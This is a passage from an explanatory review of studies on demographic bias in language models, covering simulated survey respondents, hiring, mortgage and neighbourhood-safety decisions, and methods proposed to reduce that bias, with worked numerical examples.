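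The method may have made the models look slightly worse than they are. Ivetta and colleagues created a persona for every combination of age, class, education, sex and country, and they don't mention weighting the personas by how common each combination is. If rare combinations counted as much as common ones, the models' average would be wrong even if every persona answered perfectly.

Averages are also the easiest part of a survey to reproduce. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, built a benchmark called SSDataBench that covers more of what social scientists study. It uses seven datasets on subjects such as marriage, health and income, and it tests five kinds of pattern:

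- how the answers to one question are distributed
- how two variables relate
- how well several variables together predict an outcome
- the order of events in people's lives
- how that order relates to other characteristics

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) reports tests of 15 models. When prompts contained little information about each person, the models tended to reduce varied real lives to a few simple types. Early results suggest that training on data from a particular field can help.

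More detailed personas also help. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), personas that drew on richer information about respondents did better than a simple baseline on most measures. But according to *Item-Mean Surrogates*, richer personas still fail to reproduce how particular people differ from the average. This failure may not matter for a study of public opinion, but it does matter for a firm that wants to simulate a particular customer.

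A model that gives realistic answers may still fail to predict what would change people's minds. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested three models with data from an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. They measured how closely the simulated answers resembled the real ones and how accurately the simulation predicted the experiment's effects. The two were only weakly correlated, and choosing the model or prompt with the most realistic answers sometimes made the predicted effects less accurate. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), some models reproduced the direction of effects in a test with news headlines, while others exaggerated or distorted their size.

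The other objection is that simulated respondents make groups look more uniform than they are. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research in which models told to write as members of a group reproduced outsiders' stereotypes of it and erased differences within it. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) adds that simulated answers may be less accurate and less varied for historically disadvantaged groups, older people and others who are poorly represented online. The persona study found the same loss of variety, especially for minorities. As the eta-squared example shows, such data would exaggerate how much people's opinions depend on their group. A politician or company that relied on the data could treat a divided community as if it had one opinion.

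### Where models match people well

Models do best at estimating what a group thinks on average. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) used 120 online comments that at least 50 people from each of several groups had rated as toxic or not. They asked models, and a separate set of people, to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each comment toxic. A single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than one from a person, even when that person belonged to the group. It was about as accurate as averaging the direct answers of three to five group members.

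The explanation is statistical and does not require the model to understand anyone's experience. One member's answer is unbiased but says little about the group, because members disagree. A model's estimate is somewhat biased but hardly varies. The model does better than a single member when

(model's bias)² + variance of the model's estimates < variance of opinions within the group

If 30% of a group finds a comment toxic, the variance of opinions is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Averaging four members' answers reduces the variance to about 0.05, which still leaves a standard error of 23 percentage points. A model can therefore be as accurate as the average of four people's answers and still be wrong by more than 20 points. Such a model is useful to someone who could otherwise afford only one or two raters per comment, but it can't replace a proper survey.

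Amin and colleagues' result seems to conflict with that of Ivetta and colleagues, in which two people usually did better than the models. The subjects and the instructions both differed. Ivetta and colleagues told each model to answer as one person and then averaged the answers, while Amin and colleagues asked directly for the group's percentage. Asking for the percentage suits a model that tends to give typical answers, because the model no longer has to imitate disagreement. Giving the same models both instructions, with the same questions, would show how much the instructions matter.

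Amin and colleagues expect models to do worse on small or very specific groups, because less has been written about them and more of it is stereotyped. They also argue that people remain essential where a group's participation matters in itself. Researchers are most tempted to simulate small or very specific groups because these are often the hardest to recruit for a survey, but simulated respondents are likely to be least accurate for them. Even a small human sample can help, because researchers can use it to measure a model's error and correct the estimate. *Item-Mean Surrogates* describes one such method, which reduces bias in estimates for a whole population but would not restore the missing variety among individuals.

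## Why removing the bias is hard, and what has been tried

Researchers can use a small human sample to correct the average of a simulated survey. But when a model screens applicants or rates neighbourhoods, the correction has to work on every answer. The simplest method is to remove from the input the cue that triggers the bias.

### Hiding the cue

Many employers remove names, sex and nationality from applications before anyone assesses them, but the rest of a résumé may still reveal the applicant's group. Chen and Xiao, who found almost no difference between groups in the scores that models gave, also tested how well the models could identify each group. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and added a section on community work and interests that suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Every version listed English as the only language.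 On average, the models named the intended group 76% of the time. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but were right only 9% to 69% of the time, depending on the model, when the cues were subtle.

The résumés in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, written for 100 jobs in Singapore, also varied in the languages they listed. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from languages alone. Its score for identifying sex, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.47 with languages alone to 0.77 when the résumé also listed activities, and to 0.98 when it included volunteering and hobbies as well. An employer can easily delete a list of languages, but removing every sentence that reveals ethnicity or sex is harder and would also remove some experience that matters for the job.

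Leakage does not always change the outcome. It apparently did in the Singapore test, since the best-treated and worst-treated groups differed by 6 to 7 percentage points on average, and the models largely agreed on the order of the groups. One of the test's measures was how often a résumé got the highest score for a job, which a single point can decide. This may partly explain why Chen and Xiao's average scores looked so even. The Singapore résumés used deliberately stereotyped details, such as volunteering at a mosque, so real résumés would probably reveal less.

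Gender-neutral wording can itself reveal an applicant's sex. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that sex remained easy to recover from German résumés written by language models, even after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewording. The word "Fachkraft", a neutral term for a specialist, was associated with women in the output of all three model families.

Hiding a neighbourhood's name has a more obvious drawback, because Nguyen and Lin found that models also use the name as a source of information about crime. A system could instead give the model only crime figures. Nguyen and Lin did not test this, and the quality of the ratings would be limited by the quality of the figures.

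### Training a model to give the same answer

Invariance training teaches a model to give the same output when the group in the input is swapped. If f(x, A) is the output for case x with a cue for group A, the goal is f(x, A) = f(x, B) for every case. One way to pursue it is to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

training loss = error on the task + λ × [f(x, A) − f(x, B)]²

λ sets the weight of the penalty. The first term is essential because, without it, a model could avoid the penalty entirely by giving everyone the same answer.

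One of the two objections Jain and colleagues raise to this approach is that developers have to know in advance where bias will appear, so they will mostly correct the biases they already suspect.

This objection is strong for cues that nobody has thought of, but developers don't need a complete list of cues. The automated search by Arcuschin and colleagues generates possible influences and tests them. An experiment with names and colleges, described below, also shows that a correction built from one cue can reduce the effect of another cue for the same group.

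The other objection is that swapping the group requires changing it without changing anything else. This is barely possible with a neighbourhood in a video, because the details that suggest who lives there may also help a model interpret the scene. For pictures of places, the objection is close to decisive, because staged footage could hardly provide enough varied examples for training.

For text, the objection is much weaker. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) gave four small open models two versions of each of 8,373 real mortgage applications. The versions differed only in two lines about the census tract, which gave its share of minority residents and its income relative to the metropolitan area. The researchers matched the incomes closely. Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of the applications from heavily Hispanic tracts in New York, but 34.0% of the same applications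 when they appeared to come from mostly white tracts. A developer could train on such pairs, or delete the line about minority residents.

Even in text, a swap can produce unrealistic cases. *PopResume* (2026) points out that inserting a group label into a résumé breaks the natural links between the group and the résumé's other details. A model trained on such résumés learns to ignore the label, but may still respond to a college or club associated with the group.

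Instead of using swaps, developers could penalise any link that remains between a model's ratings and a neighbourhood's racial make-up among places with similar crime and income. This requires a trusted measure of the right answer. Crime records are a rough measure for safety ratings, but there is no equivalent for judging whether a doorbell video justifies calling the police.

### Instructions in the prompt

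Telling a model not to discriminate takes far fewer resources than retraining it, and early results were encouraging. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2 on 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa, using profiles about a paragraph long. (The questions became the DiscrimEval benchmark.) Without special instructions, the model favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disadvantaged people over 60.

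The researchers then added statements to the prompt. One said that discrimination was illegal, and another asked the model to decide as if it had never seen the person's protected characteristics. With these two statements, the average gap across the groups fell to about 0.15 in log odds, a difference that would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to about 54%. The decisions still correlated with the original ones at about 0.92, so the model had not started giving everyone the same answer.

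Later tests with longer and more realistic prompts were less encouraging. Karvonen and Marks found the gaps in favour of Black candidates after adding details about Meta, even though every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, one of them from Tamkin and colleagues. No instruction was reliably the best. With GPT-4o, a short legal reminder left a gap of 1.3 percentage points and the other three left 7 to 10. With Mistral Small, the instruction from Tamkin and colleagues left 4 points and the others 13 to 15. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, that same instruction left 11 points, twice the gap left by the best of the four. Each figure comes from only about 220 to 240 pairs of applications, so some of this variation is noise.

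Other tasks show the same inconsistency. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic guidance for users in India, tested the sentence "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased." The sentence reduced bias in many models, made almost no difference to DeepSeek V3.2 in English, and increased bias in GLM 5.1. In the Singapore hiring test, asking for reasons did not reliably help either, and average gaps grew slightly.

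In the mortgage study, Agarwal and colleagues tried three instructions. One prohibited the tract's characteristics, which were the lines that differed between prompts, from influencing the decision or the reasons for it. The instructions did not consistently reduce the gaps, and in some conditions they widened them.

The same study shows that a model can treat applicants unequally even when its decisions are equal. Mistral 7B denied the two versions of an application at almost the same rate, but when it denied both, it usually listed more reasons for the version from the minority tract. This difference was significant in 12 of 15 comparisons. A rejected borrower may have to deal with each reason before applying again. Across the models, the instructions also widened the gap in how often the reason was "Other", which gives the borrower nothing specific to fix or dispute.

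### Changing the model's internal representations

Some researchers try to remove the group from the model's own calculations. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of one) as a long list of numbers called an activation. Activations for inputs about different groups tend to differ along a consistent direction, and Karvonen and Marks located and neutralised that direction in four steps:

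1. They ran the model on short profiles from Tamkin and colleagues' test and averaged the activations for each group, such as Black and White people, at every layer.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number by its usual spread, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction u.
3. They measured how far each group's average lies along u and took the midpoint, b.
4. Whenever the model read a new application, they moved every activation v to that midpoint:

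v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the activation's position along the direction u. If the two groups' average positions are 3 and 7, the midpoint is 5, so an activation at 6.5 moves to 5. The parts of the activation at right angles to u stay the same. The researchers did this for race and sex together. Setting the position to zero instead of the midpoint severely damaged the Gemma 3 models.

The table shows the results with the Meta prompt, averaged over the four instructions.

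| Model | Gap with names, before and after | Gap with colleges, before and after | Change in general knowledge score | Change in share of candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | +11.6, −0.6 | +7.6, −1.0 | −0.1 | −6.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +2.1, −0.5 | +2.3, +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +3.8, +0.5 | +2.6, +1.0 | −1.1 | +3.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +10.3, +0.2 | +7.6, −2.1 | −3.7 | +13.5 |

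*All figures are in percentage points. A positive gap favours Black candidates.*

The correction came from profiles in which names or explicit labels indicated the group. Its most impressive result was on résumés without names, where the only clue was a line about an alumni network at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). It removed most of the gap there too.

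Some of the gaps are larger than the averages, however. With one instruction, Gemma 3 12B went from favouring the historically Black colleges by 8.6 points to favouring the other colleges by 4.5.

The correction also changed who got an interview. In Mistral Small, it closed the gap by lowering the acceptance rate for Black candidates from about 46% to 33%, while the rate for White candidates stayed near 34%. In Gemma 3 12B, it raised the rate for both groups to about 67%, well above either group's earlier rate. Equalising two rates does not by itself raise both above the higher one, although Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias. An employer would have to recheck whether the model was accepting the right people.

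The method needs access to a model's internals, so the company that runs a closed model could apply it, but its customers cannot. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) also warns that information about a group can be entangled with information the task requires, and that incomplete removal can give a false sense of protection.

A model may also strongly encode race even when its decisions show no racial gap. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved applications with Black and White names at the same rate, but the difference between its average activations for the two groups grew through almost all of its layers.

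Tripathy and Buckmann then added a multiple of that difference to the activations in the middle layers, and nearly all the affected decisions reversed. In Gemma 3, pushing applications with White names towards the average for Black names turned approvals into denials, while the opposite push had little effect. Qwen2.5 showed the reverse pattern. The researchers conclude that training leaves information about race in the model but suppresses its influence, and that later changes to the model could restore the bias. They produced a consistent bias by adjusting fewer than 6,000 numbers in one layer.

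The reversals are less alarming than they sound, because the researchers added 5 to 40 times the average difference between the groups, which may push a model into states that no real application would produce. The experiment shows that someone could exploit the information, but ordinary applicants with these names were treated alike.

### Preference training

Preference training shows a model pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. Developers commonly use it to shape a model's general behaviour. *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness* (Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti, 2024) adapted it to reduce bias in clinical advice.

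They started with about 1,500 medical questions that did not mention the patient's group. A stronger model, Google's Gemini, answered each one. Gemini also rewrote the question to include a randomly chosen race, ethnicity or gender, and the model in training answered the new version twice. A program compared the two answers with Gemini's answer to the original question, and the one closer in meaning became the preferred answer. The model then learned from these pairs by reducing

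loss = −log σ[(β/|y₁|) log π(y₁) − (β/|y₂|) log π(y₂) − γ]

where y₁ is the preferred answer, y₂ the other one, |y| an answer's length and π(y) the probability the model gives it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, β sets the scale, and γ is the margin by which the preferred answer should win. In effect, this is a form of invariance training in which the answer to the neutral question is the target.

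The researchers tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on pain treatment, referrals, medical imaging and triage. Before training, OpenBioLLM, one of the two specialised medical models, had differences of more than 15 percentage points between patient groups on 6 of 10 questions, and one difference reached 35 points. After training, the differences were smaller in all four models, and those in triage were no longer statistically significant. Accuracy on 500 biomedical questions did not fall much. The method worked almost as well when each model acted as its own teacher.

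These results are promising, but they do not show what caused the improvement. As Poulain and colleagues acknowledge, both answers in a pair can be fair, or both unfair, so the training rewards similarity to the teacher rather than fairness. Training a comparison model on the same questions without the added demographics would show whether those details mattered. The training also named the patient's group explicitly, so it may not help when the only cue to the group is dialect or a past conversation.

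Preference training can also create gaps between groups. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that Claude 2 might have favoured some groups because it overgeneralised from training meant to counteract racism and sexism. They call this speculation, but it would fit the many later tests in which models favour women and minority applicants.

### Refusal and human review

A refusal leaves the decision to the user, who can reword the question or ask a different model. It prevents a biased answer but may not treat groups equally, because refusals can also vary with the group. Suppose a model recommends calling the police in 20% of the cases it answers, whatever the neighbourhood, but refuses 80% of cases from one area and 70% from another. It would recommend a call in 4% of all cases from the first area and 6% from the second. GPT-4's refusals in the Ring study seemed to vary with the neighbourhood, although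 the evidence was weak.

Human review makes a person responsible for the final decision. This helps if the reviewer notices the bias, which is difficult when looking at one case at a time. In an example from Karvonen and Marks, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed the same résumé, of an IT specialist with a military background, under two names. It accepted Tamika Williams because her skills would transfer to a private company, but rejected Todd Baker partly because he lacked experience in modern technology firms. Either explanation looks reasonable to a reviewer who sees only that one.

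Human reviewers can also introduce their own bias, and removing names does not prevent this. When 32 volunteers read résumés from the Singapore test, they identified the applicants' sex and ethnicity almost perfectly once they had seen all the activities, hobbies and languages. Tamkin and colleagues warn that people tend to defer to automated advice, and that adding a human adviser is not enough of a safeguard by itself.

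None of these studies measured whether refusal or human review narrows the gap between groups. A study could test this by randomly assigning the same files to reviewers who see the model's advice and reviewers who do not, with the names swapped in half of the files. Reviewers might also do better if they saw the model's answers to the same file under several names.

### Why a fix for names may not work for neighbourhoods

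Suppose a model scores a résumé 72 under one name and 70 under another, and the average gap over many such pairs is 2 points. The name must be the cause because nothing else differs. Lowering the first group's scores by 1 point and raising the second group's by 1 gives both versions of this résumé 71. This removes the average gap and keeps the differences between stronger and weaker résumés within each group.

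Suppose the same model rates the safety of 100 neighbourhoods, half of them mostly Hispanic. Crime is high in 40 of the mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods and in 10 of the others. The model starts from 8, subtracts 2 for high crime and subtracts another 1 if the neighbourhood is mostly Hispanic. Only the 1-point deduction is unjustified. The correction for applicants' names might not change these ratings, because the model may not represent people's names and places' reputations along the same direction. Karvonen and Marks did not test the correction on places.

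A developer could build a new correction from the neighbourhoods' own ratings. Mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods average 5.4 and the others 7.6, so moving both groups to the midpoint adds 1.1 to the first and subtracts 1.1 from the second.

| Neighbourhood | Original rating | After moving both groups to the midpoint | With the name hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low crime, not mostly Hispanic | 8 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
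| Low crime, mostly Hispanic | 7 | 8.1 | 6.5 |
| High crime, not mostly Hispanic | 6 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| High crime, mostly Hispanic | 5 | 6.1 | 6.5 |

Crime accounted for 1.2 points of the original 2.2-point gap, so giving the two groups the same average went too far. A mostly Hispanic neighbourhood now gets 1.2 points more than another with the same level of crime. Hiding the name removes the unfair 1 point of the gap, but also the warning about crime.

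The right correction here raises or lowers each score by half a point, so that every low-crime neighbourhood gets 7.5 and every high-crime one gets 5.5. To work out that amount, the developer has to compare neighbourhoods with similar crime but different residents, and a city as segregated as Chicago has few such pairs.
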